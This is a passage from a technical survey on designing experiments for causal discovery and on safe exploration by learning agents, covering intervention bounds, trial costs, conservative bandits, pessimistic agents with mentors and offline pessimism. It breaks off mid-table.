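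Changing several variables at once is faster. An experiment shows the direction of the arrow between two variables if it randomises exactly one of them. Take eight variables and number them from 0 to 7 in binary, 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable with a 1 as its first digit, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two of the numbers differ in some digit, so three experiments cover all 28 pairs. Variable 111 is randomised every time, which hides the arrows into it, so the agent also needs one round of plain observation. In general, log₂(N) + 1 rounds are enough. If an experiment may change at most k variables, with k less than half of N, the bound is

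(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂(k)

For 64 variables, this means 63 experiments on one variable at a time, 19 on up to eight at a time, or seven with no limit. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) shows that the lower bounds for experiments on a limited number of variables also hold for adaptive algorithms.

Adaptive choice helps a great deal when the graph is simpler. In a chain of 1,000 variables with no colliders, one variable is the origin and every arrow points away from it, so there are 1,000 possible graphs. The agent first changes the middle variable. If one neighbour doesn't respond, the origin lies on that side, and the agent can repeat the test in the middle of that half. This search takes at most nine experiments. A plan fixed in advance needs 500, because it has to include at least one variable from every pair of neighbours. If the agent can choose experiments in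 two rounds, it needs 43. It first tests about 22 evenly spaced variables, then every second variable in the stretch that must contain the origin.

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, proved how the number of rounds trades off against the number of experiments for any causal graph. With n variables and r rounds, an agent may need about r · n^(1/r) times as many single-variable experiments as it would need to confirm a correct guess of the graph. Using more than about log n rounds brings no further gain.

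An agent could also learn the whole chain in one experiment by randomising every second variable at the same time. According to *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (2018), a fixed plan needs log₂(χ) experiments, rounded up, if χ colours are enough to colour the variables so that no two linked ones match. A chain needs only two colours, so one experiment is enough. But that experiment disturbs 500 variables, whereas the nine adaptive ones disturb nine in total, so the plan with the fewest experiments can be the one an operator is least willing to allow.

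All these counts assume unlimited data from each experiment, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) drops the last two assumptions and proves that loops and hidden causes together can require more and larger experiments than loops alone. To detect a hidden common cause of two variables when one also directly affects the other, its method compares observational data with experimental data. In the restart example, we could tell from the gap between 72% in the log and 60% in a randomised trial that something was influencing both restarts and health.

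### What one experiment costs

The restart trial counts as a single experiment in these bounds, yet it takes a month. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% healthy, the number of hours needed with a restart, and again without one, is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.7 · 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Each restart raises the chance of an unhealthy hour by 10 percentage points, so the 350 restarts cause about 35 extra unhealthy hours.

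Oddly, milder harms cost more to detect. If a restart lowered health by only 5 points, the trial would need about 1,370 restarts and cause 69 extra unhealthy hours. If it lowered health by 40 points, 21 restarts would be enough and would cause about eight. But an agent that had already committed itself to 350 restarts would cause 140. It should therefore watch the results as they arrive and stop when they are clear enough, using a rule that allows for the repeated looks. (Testing at the 5% level every hour would produce far more than 5% false alarms.)

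*Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (Elahi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of stopping rule into causal discovery. Its algorithm counts samples instead of experiments, and runs until it reaches a chosen level of confidence in one graph. It also makes better use of the log, which, if there are no hidden causes, is enough to calculate what each candidate graph predicts for an experiment. In the two-variable memory example, the two graphs predicted that 75% and 40% of hours would be slow if someone forced memory use high. The agent already knows both predictions, so it needs no control group. About 15 hours would be enough to tell the graphs apart by the same standards as the restart trial.

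### Budgets, bans and missed targets

Variables also differ in how much they cost to change. *From Observation to Orientation* (Elrefaey and Pan, 2025) gives each variable one cost for changing it and another for only observing it. A solver then picks the set of variables to change that resolves as many uncertain pairs as possible, subject to a budget for the round and a limit on how many variables change together. After the experiment, the algorithm uses Meek's rules to infer any further arrows that the known ones imply, without more experiments.

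A ban is simple to add to such a program, since the designers only have to remove the variable from the list of possible targets. But the ban may make another variable worth changing, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) shows for agents that look for the best action. Suppose that cache size affects memory use, that memory use affects response time, and that nothing else connects the three. An agent that can set memory use directly has no reason to change the cache size. If it may not set memory use, it can affect response time only by changing the cache size.

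Sometimes the agent aims at one variable and hits another. In gene editing, for example, a tool meant for one gene can also cut others. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) assumes that the agent knows how often each action hits each variable and can see afterwards what it hit. An action reveals the direction of an arrow between two variables only if it hits exactly one of them. Suppose a script restarts the intended service 90% of the time and, independently, restarts a neighbouring service 30% of the time. It restarts exactly one of them with probability 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 66%, so the agent needs about one and a half attempts on average.

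Choo and colleagues proved that such an agent may need about n times as many actions as one that already knows the graph and only has to confirm it. Their algorithm comes much closer to the best possible performance on the hardest graph that fits the log. But their model penalizes the action itself rather than its effects, so it doesn't record a violation if the action affects the neighbouring service and the agent was forbidden to restart that service.

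An agent can also change a setting by a smaller amount, for instance by lowering a server's memory limit by 2% instead of 10%. Choo and colleagues note that weaker interventions can still reveal the direction of arrows, under extra conditions. However, smaller changes require more data. If the 10% cut reduced health by 10 points and the 2% cut by 2 points, the smaller cut would need about 8,400 hours in each group instead of 350, and would cause about 170 extra unhealthy hours instead of 35. Small changes are therefore a poor way to reduce total harm when harm is proportional to the size of the change. They make sense when harm may rise sharply past some threshold, such as a memory limit below which the server starts corrupting files.

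### Searching for a good action within limits

Finding a good action often matters more than learning the complete causal graph. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty at untried settings to choose the next trial. Aglietti, Malek and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization*, added a causal graph and limits on side effects. In one of their simulations, the agent tries to lower patients' prostate specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, by setting their aspirin, statins and calorie intake. Their average body mass index must stay below 25.

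The algorithm first prunes the combinations of variables it could set. Three variables give seven combinations. The algorithm can use the graph to remove redundant ones, where an added variable would affect neither the goal nor a constraint, and the log to remove more. Here the patients' average body mass index was already too high, and only calorie intake could lower it, so only the four combinations that included calorie intake remained.

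Next, the algorithm models the goal and the constraint for each remaining combination, either separately or jointly. The joint model uses the fact that calorie intake affects both PSA and body mass, so a trial's result for one improves the prediction of the other. The algorithm takes its starting estimates from the log.

The algorithm then scores the possible trials. In the simplest version, the score is the expected improvement on the best permitted result so far, multiplied by the probability of meeting the constraints and divided by the number of variables changed. Suppose two trials each change one variable. The first should lower PSA by 4 units and has a 50% chance of meeting the limit, so it scores 2. The second should lower PSA by 3 units and has a 90% chance, so it scores 2.7 and runs first. This scoring penalizes risky trials but doesn't forbid them. If the first trial were expected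 to lower PSA by 10 units, it would score 5 and run first despite its 50% chance of breaking the limit.

After each trial, the algorithm updates its models and scores everything again. With 100 records in the log, the joint model that made most use of the graph kept all its trials in the PSA simulation within the limit and found the best action fastest. With only 10 records, its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate and it never settled on the best action, while a method that ignored the graph did better. In a simulation of protein signalling, 99.13% of the joint model's trials met the constraints, but it needed about 10 more trials than less cautious methods. Aglietti and colleagues think the extra trials are worthwhile because each failure would suppress a protein that healthy cells need. The method that ignored the graph had no failures in that simulation because it set the constrained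 proteins directly to permitted levels.

Their algorithm takes the causal graph as given, so it learns how strong the effects are but not what causes what. If an arrow is missing from the graph, pruning may delete the best action before the first trial. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, tested seven methods of this family on 13 datasets. No method was best on every dataset, methods without a causal graph sometimes did as well, and the rankings could change substantially when the researchers supplied a wrong graph. They list realistic cost models as an open problem.

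### A learned experimenter

The methods described so far use scoring rules that people wrote. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) instead trained a small language model to learn from experience which experiments to choose. ACE also starts with the correct graph and has to learn how each variable depends on its direct causes. At each step it proposes four interventions and finds out how much each would improve a copy of its current model. It runs the best one, and training makes proposals like it more likely and proposals like the worst one less likely.

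On a system of five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method that picks the most informative experiment at each step and 2.21 for random choice, all with the same budget. ACE had learned to make 99.8% of its interventions on the two causes of the system's only collider. ACE was run five times and the Bayesian method three times. One of ACE's runs failed to learn a curved relationship elsewhere in the system, which raised ACE's mean error to 0.92. With 30 variables, ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, against about 5.8 for random choice. ACE's error at the end of training averaged 4.13 and varied widely between the three runs, so a user would have to know when to stop training.

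The budget also leaves out most of the experiments. ACE runs all four of its proposals on the real system to compare them, but Cooper and Velasquez count only the one it selects. They reply that this happens only in training and that the Bayesian method also compares many candidates, but that method compares them by simulation. The uncounted trials alone don't explain ACE's success, since random proposals with the same comparison step had an error of 2.10. But an agent with limited permission to experiment would need a simulator to train this way, because it couldn't run all those trials on the system it has to protect.

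### When the cheapest experiment is not safe

Most of this work penalizes interventions without accounting for whether the damage can be undone. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most, because it measures an intervention by how far it departs from the present state. Its algorithm experiments until the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention within a set distance of that state. If the true model was on the original list, the agent can then predict the results of all those interventions without running them. On image classifiers this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee could fail without warning when a classifier bypassed a component that every candidate model relied on, and 20 random checks exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Distance is also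 an imperfect measure of danger, because switching off the only backup changes just one variable.

Choosing experiments for their information can lead an agent towards danger. An experiment is informative only if the remaining models predict different results, and the predictions differ greatly when one model predicts a disaster and another predicts no change. The memory example shows this on a small scale. Forcing memory use high settles the question in about 15 hours, but causes around five extra slow hours if memory use causes the slowness. Forcing it low takes about 30 hours, because the two predictions, 17% and 40% slow, are closer together, but neither graph predicts any extra slow hours from it. An agent that minimises only the number of samples would choose the high setting.

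Penalizing dangerous experiments more heavily would help with harms that add up, such as hours when the server is slow. Irreversible harm is harder to include, because these algorithms assume that each new experiment acts on the same system as the last. A restart that destroys the server's data violates that assumption, because it leaves the agent with a different system and perhaps no chance to run the remaining experiments.

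Some recent methods do prioritize safety. In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) developed an algorithm to learn which settings of a 5G mobile network keep its service within agreed limits. The algorithm first observes the network without intervening, and uses a causal graph to infer which settings are probably safe. It then expands this set through interventions, choosing those expected to yield the most information for their cost while keeping the risk of a violation low. On a test network, it needed up to ten times less data than methods that did not use the graph. Hammar and colleagues proved that the settings it accepts are safe with a specified probability. A network can usually recover from the harms involved, such as slow or dropped traffic.

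Their engineers could also supply the graph, with 220 variables and 367 arrows, because they knew how the network was built. *CIVeX* (2026), a system that checks the actions of language-model agents, allows for several candidate graphs. It approves an action only if the low end of the estimated effect is at least zero under every graph. If the true graph is among them and the estimates are sound, the chance of carrying out a harmful action stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. Service restarts are one of its six kinds of test task. But an agent that applied this rule to every restart could never begin the restart trial, because before the trial it can't rule out that restarts do harm.

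## Proofs about exploring under a safety constraint

An agent that must show an action is harmless before taking it can never try anything new unless it already knows something relevant to that action. Proofs about safe exploration usually assume that it does. Some assume that similar actions do similar amounts of harm, some allow the agent a small loss, and some let it ask a mentor.

### Expanding a safe set

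Suppose an agent controls the speed of a machine. Harm must not exceed 1, and the designers know that harm changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of speed. The agent runs the machine at 10 and measures harm of 0.5. Going up to 15 can add at most another 0.5, so every speed up to 15 is safe. The agent then tries 15 and measures 0.8, so speeds up to 17 are also safe. If the measurements are noisy, the agent uses the top of each uncertainty interval, which makes the steps shorter.

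With this method, the agent can't cross a harmful stretch. Suppose harm reaches the limit of 1 at a speed of 18, stays above it until 22, and falls to 0.2 at 30, where the machine also works best. Since harm rises by at most 0.1 per unit, harm at any speed x below 18 must be at least 1 − 0.1 · (18 − x). A reading at x can therefore certify at most the next 18 − x units as safe, so the agent can't get past 18. Jumping from 17 to 30 would keep harm within the limit, but the agent couldn't know this even if it knew the harm at every speed up to 18, because harm could also keep rising after 18.

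The agent set the speed itself, so its readings show how speed affects harm. A log of speeds chosen by engineers could mislead it. If the engineers had used a speed of 15 only in quiet hours, when harm is 0.3 lower, the log would show harm of 0.5 at that speed instead of 0.8. The same rule would then certify speeds up to 20, which is inside the harmful stretch.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent has to certify whole policies. Their algorithm, ActSafe, starts with at least one policy that it knows to be safe. It learns a model of how its actions change the world and keeps track of every version of the model that still fits the data. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

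P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here P(π′) is the expected cost of the old policy under the worst model that fits, D is a limit on how much the two policies' costs can differ, and d is the maximum allowed cost. In the machine example, these were 0.5, 0.1 × 5 and 1.

ActSafe first runs the safe policies whose results it can predict least well, because reducing that uncertainty lets it certify more policies as safe. Later it tries to maximize reward. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also guarantees that the agent ends up close to the best policy it can reach from its starting set, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly to actions, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that each episode starts afresh.

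In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning. A version without pessimism incurred some but ended with a higher reward. For robots that steer by camera, the model is a neural network that is untrained at first, so it can't certify any policy as safe. As and colleagues therefore had the agent first learn about safety from 200,000 steps of unrestricted exploration, a warm-up period in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, and afterwards ActSafe broke the safety limits much less than competing methods.

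### Spending a small allowance

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. A conservative bandit adds a floor on performance, set at a fixed share of what a baseline policy would have earned, so the agent can earn a little less than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.7 a round and the agent has to keep 90% of that, or 0.63. Each baseline round then adds 0.07 to the agent's surplus. An untried action might earn nothing, so the agent needs a surplus of 0.63 before trying one. Building that surplus takes nine baseline rounds, so the agent can explore about one round in ten.

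*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) turns this accounting into an algorithm. In each round, the algorithm finds the action that would be best if its uncertain estimates were as favourable as possible. It takes that action only if its total reward would stay above the floor even if the estimates were as unfavourable as possible. Otherwise it follows the baseline. The paper proves that the number of baseline rounds stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. Caution therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the total reward lost, and that amount is larger when the permitted loss is smaller.

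In the earlier example of the server whose log omits the load, the engineers keep the server healthy 65% of the time. The agent must achieve at least 90% of that, or 58.5%. Every tenth hour, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to restart the server, and it leaves the other nine hours to the engineers. Load still can't influence the coin, so the coin-toss hours show the same fall of about 10 points as a full trial would.

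The agent needs about 700 coin-toss hours to detect this. At one hour in ten, that would take nearly ten months, but the agent can soon toss the coin more often. After 1,000 hours it has tossed the coin 100 times, and the server was healthy in about 65 of those hours, so the low end of a 95% interval for the healthy rate is about 55%. The agent can now count those 100 hours as at least 55 healthy ones instead of none. Each further coin-toss hour uses up only 0.035 of that surplus, the difference between 58.5% and 55%. The agent can therefore toss the coin every hour and finish after about 1,600 hours, or just over two months.

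The agent learns the true effect more slowly if it tosses the coin less often, but if it were banned from tossing the coin at all, it would have only the engineers' confounded decisions to learn from and could never identify the effect.

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm explores by always choosing the most promising action, not by randomizing. This can also separate causes from correlates if the agent's choices are unrelated to the hidden load. The simplest version learns only from its exploratory rounds, but a later version, for baselines whose reward is unknown, learns from the baseline rounds too. If the baseline is a team of engineers who can see the load, the later version would mix their confounded decisions with its own experiments. The proof rules this out by assuming that anything the recorded features leave out is noise unrelated to the action.

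A limit on average reward is too weak when each round affects a different person. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the expected reward to stay above a floor in every round, with high probability. Its motivating example is a clinical trial of combined treatments, where one patient's good result can't make up for another's bad one. The algorithm mixes the usual treatment with a randomly chosen alternative. If the usual treatment has an expected reward of 0.7, the floor is 0.63, and the alternative's expected reward might be zero, then the alternative can be up to 10% of the mixture.

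Randomisation is therefore still possible under a strict limit, but effects are harder to detect. If effects are proportional to dose, as the proof assumes, a 10% dose has a tenth of the full effect, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many patients. The algorithm can move further from the usual treatment as it learns which mixtures are safe. Some actions can't be diluted. An agent with one server can't carry out a tenth of a restart, though an agent with ten similar servers could restart one of them.

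These guarantees also depend on being able to return to the baseline. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is harder when actions change the state of the world. In a bandit problem, a baseline round always adds to the allowance. But if an earlier experiment has damaged the server's files, the engineers' usual policy may no longer keep the server healthy 65% of the time, and following it may add nothing. Garcelon and colleagues proved that an agent can still explore within such a limit if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Their proof therefore doesn't cover environments where actions can cause irreversible harm.

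### Trying everything

Without that assumption, an agent that is certain to find the best policy is in serious danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. In each of these environments, such an agent must eventually act as well as possible from its current situation. This standard is lenient in one way, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap meets it once it acts as well as the trap allows.

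They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. It is incapacitated if it eventually stops encountering recognisable situations in which some course of action would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. They chose the word "incapacitated" because someone who can't reach anything dangerous can't use most ordinary tools. The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.

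The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every action in any situation that recurs. Suppose it tries an action five times in such a situation and then never again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one except that a sixth try brings maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try the action again, and the same argument applies after any number of tries.

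If one of an agent's available actions has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries of that action and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Unless the action becomes unavailable, the agent is eventually destroyed.

The theorem doesn't specify when this happens. "Every computable environment" is also a very demanding standard, because it includes worlds in which jumping off a cliff has killed everyone so far but will make the next person happy forever. An agent that can rule out such worlds in advance doesn't have to test them. Causal knowledge from other sources, such as physics or a reliable graph, therefore lets an agent leave a dangerous action untried without giving up any expected benefit.

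An agent can also accept that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability. It has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this action always gives 0, and a 25% chance that it gives 1 immediately. One early try is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying and will never find out if the action starts giving rewards later.

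### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent could leave dangerous exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own and lets the mentor act when it expects to learn enough from exploring. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added pessimism to this design. Their agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world. It collects the most probable models until they account for a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor acts if, under those two models, the mentor's reward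 would sufficiently exceed the agent's worst-case reward, or if every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

This agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and defers with a probability that falls to zero. It also probably never causes an unprecedented event, meaning one that has not happened before in its history. For an event E, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it is at most

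(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave the true model. The constant c compares this with the probability it gave a false twin of that model, which is the same except that all reward stops forever once E happens.

The proof depends on that twin. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always has the twin among its models. Causing E is worth nothing in the twin's world, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. For instance, if w is 10% and c is 1%, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk to 1%.

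Designers don't have to describe the events they fear, which is a big advantage. But the agent avoids new events whether they are good or bad, so which experiments take place depends on what the mentor tends to do. If nobody has ever restarted the server at high load, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't be the first to do so, and it learns the effect only if the mentor tries it.

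The agent can do better than the mentor when the mentor's actions vary. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much reward as the other. The coin tosses in effect give the agent data from a randomised trial, so it comes to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The guarantees require the agent's models of the world to include the true one and its models of the mentor to include the mentor's actual policy. Computing the agent's beliefs is also infeasible except in very simple cases.

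### When the agent has to keep asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid that computation and study how often an agent needs its mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

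To let the agent use an answer more than once, they assume local generalisation. If the mentor's action is π(x) at input x and π(x′) at another input x′, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant. In other words, advice given for a similar input is nearly as safe as advice for this one.

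Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, though the mentor never would. Suppose the agent faces a million inputs, spread evenly over a line divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing one doesn't help the agent work out the others. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Under local generalisation with L = 1, these actions can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. The agent's chance of surviving all of them is then about 1 in 77,000.

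The agent can do far better if the mentor follows a rule from a known and sufficiently simple class, such as "restart when the load is below some threshold". For some classes, including this one, the proof also requires some randomness in the inputs, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. The algorithm gives more weight to rules that have matched the mentor's answers and usually acts on one of them. It asks for help if the mentor has not taken the action it is about to take on a close enough earlier input. Asking in these cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while learning the rule limits the number of mistakes. As the run gets longer, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking fall to zero.

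The rate at which the agent asks questions can fall very slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions if each input is described by one number, and about 720,000 if it is described by ten. These are upper limits, so the agent might need fewer questions, but they don't guarantee it much independence in a complicated environment.

In this model, an action may end the run but does not otherwise change later inputs. A year later, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must earn reward in a world where some changes are permanent. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help cannot tell which is which.

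With a mentor and the same kinds of assumptions, they proved that the agent's average loss per step, compared with a mentor who starts in the same place, falls to zero, as does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. The agent needs no resets or prior knowledge of the environment, and the result holds even if it never sees the same state twice. The proof reuses the earlier guarantee by using certain probabilities of moving from one state to another as the "chance of avoiding catastrophe."

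The agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one measuring 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. They usually carry almost the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will wrongly treat them as similar.

### A trap and no mentor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how caution affects an agent that has nobody to ask for help. The agent had two options, which gave 1 point with probabilities of 30% and 70%, but it didn't know which was which. Neither option could lose points in a safe world, but in a risky world the 70% option sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points.

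An ordinary Bayesian agent must assign a probability to the world being risky. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave that probability unspecified, and it values each option by its expected reward in the worse of the two kinds of world, risky or not. It still uses ordinary probabilities for which option gives more reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
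| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents here always chose the option that looked best. The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it lost far more reward. The better option pays 0.4 points more per round on average, so an agent that chose the worse option 99 times would have a regret of 39.6. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided a 1.5% chance of losing 1,000 points, which is an expected loss of about 15 points if the trap is sprung once.

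In the safe worlds, the agent can learn which option gives more reward and still mistakenly avoid it, because it can't rule out the trap without taking the risk. This mistake is different from acting on a correlate. A mentor who knew whether the world was safe could resolve the agent's uncertainty with one answer.

### A mentor who knows more than the agent

The mentor theorems all assume that the mentor acts on information the agent also has. In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's action depends only on the current input or state, which the agent sees. In the models of Cohen and his co-authors, it depends on the history the mentor and agent share, and on chance. Real mentors often have information the agent lacks. For example, an engineer may restart a server because its fan sounds wrong, and the agent may have no microphone.

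Suppose the server has a fault in half of all hours, and only the engineer can hear it. Restarting helps when there is a fault and does damage when there isn't. The engineer restarts the server exactly when there is a fault. The table shows how often the server stays healthy.

| Action | With a fault | Without a fault | If always taken | In the engineer's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 90% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
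| No restart | 20% | 95% | 57.5% | 95% |

The engineer keeps the server healthy 92.5% of the time. An agent that restarts it as often as the engineer does, but at random, in half of all hours, keeps it healthy about 66% of the time. Another agent compares the results of the engineer's actions. It finds that the server was healthy 95% of the time without a restart and 90% with one, so it never restarts the server, which is then healthy only 57.5% of the time. More examples won't correct this, because the error comes from a confounder that the examples don't record.

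The safeguards in the proofs don't detect the problem. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when an input looks unfamiliar, but here a faulty hour looks exactly like a sound one. Because the distance between the two inputs is zero, the assumption of local generalisation would require the engineer's two answers to be equally safe in either hour. But following the sound-hour answer in a faulty hour lowers the chance of a healthy server from 90% to 20%, so the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

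Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar weakness. It updates its model of the world in the same way whether it or the mentor chose the action, so it would treat the engineer's restarts as if they were its own. If it instead recorded who acted and learned separately from each, it could not learn from the engineer's examples what happens when it acts by itself, so it would have to explore.

No algorithm can let the agent both match the engineer and become independent, however long it learns. Without information about the fault, the agent's best policy is to restart the server every hour, which keeps it healthy 75% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the engineer's rate, the agent would have to let the engineer decide in about 94% of hours.

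Hidden knowledge is harmless in some cases. Let Z be what the agent observes before acting, and suppose that once Z is known, nothing else that influences the mentor's action X is related to the outcome Y except through X. If the agent copies the mentor's frequencies for each value of Z, its results are distributed as

Σ_z P(z) Σ_x P(x | z) · P(y | x, z) = P(y)

which is exactly the mentor's own distribution. For example, a worn fan may harm the server only by heating it. If the agent can read the temperature, it can do as well as the engineer without hearing the fan. It must still learn to use the right variables, and trained imitators sometimes rely on a mere correlate of the mentor's action even when they can see its true cause, a failure called causal confusion.

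The condition fails in the clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues, where physicians chose treatments based on the patient's age, which the agent can't see. A cautious agent that learned only from these physicians would choose the worse treatment, but a small randomised trial would show which treatment is better.

A mentor could supervise such a trial by letting the coin decide in a few hours when a failure would do little damage. The engineer would have to choose those hours without listening to the fan. If the engineer instead vetoed every choice that seemed wrong, cancelling restarts in hours without a fault and ordering them in hours with one, the coin would no longer decide anything, and the results would be the same as in the engineer's own examples. Letting the coin decide would show the agent that restarting every hour is better than never restarting. To do as well as the engineer,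 the agent would also need to know about the fault, so it should ask what the engineer heard as well as what to do.

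## Pessimistic learning from logged data

An agent that learns only from a log can't test whether an action that looks good really is good. Some actions look good because they happened to succeed the few times anyone tried them, and a pessimistic agent avoids most of these. But ordinary pessimism doesn't protect against actions that look good because people took them when success was likely anyway.

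### Lucky actions

Suppose a log records the results of two repair scripts. Script A fixed the fault 4 times out of 4, and script B fixed it 800 times out of 1,000. A greedy learner compares the averages, 100% and 80%, and chooses A. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals. A's interval runs from 40% to 100%, because a script that works only 40% of the time still has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding four times in a row. B's interval runs from 77% to 82%, so the pessimistic learner chooses B.

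A log that covers many rarely used actions will often contain a perfect record by chance. Suppose engineers tried 20 scripts four times each, and each script has a true success rate of 50%. There is a 72% chance that at least one script worked all four times. The greedy learner would then choose that script over B, and if B's true success rate is 80%, its choice would succeed 30 percentage points less often. The pessimistic learner needs wider intervals to be 95% sure that all 21 are right at once. Their lower ends are about 19% for a script with a perfect record and 76% for B, so it still chooses B.

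### Where the shortfall comes from

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turned this idea into a general proof. They study the shortfall of a learned policy π̂, which is the expected reward of the best policy π* minus that of π̂. Let Q̂_h(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the value of action a in situation s at step h. Let ι_h(s, a) be the true value minus this estimate, with later steps counted at the learner's own estimates so that each error belongs to one step. Then

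shortfall = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h, π*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)]

Here E_π is an average over what happens under policy π, and Q̂_h(s, π) is the estimated value of the actions that π takes in s. The three terms, in order, are:

- spurious correlation, the amount by which the learner overestimates the actions it chooses;
- intrinsic uncertainty, the amount by which it underestimates the best policy's actions;
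- optimisation error, the amount by which its own estimates favour the best policy's actions over the ones it chooses. This is never positive for a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate.

If A really works 50% of the time and B 80%, the terms for the two learners are, in percentage points:

| Learner | Estimates for A and B | Choice | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Shortfall |
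|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
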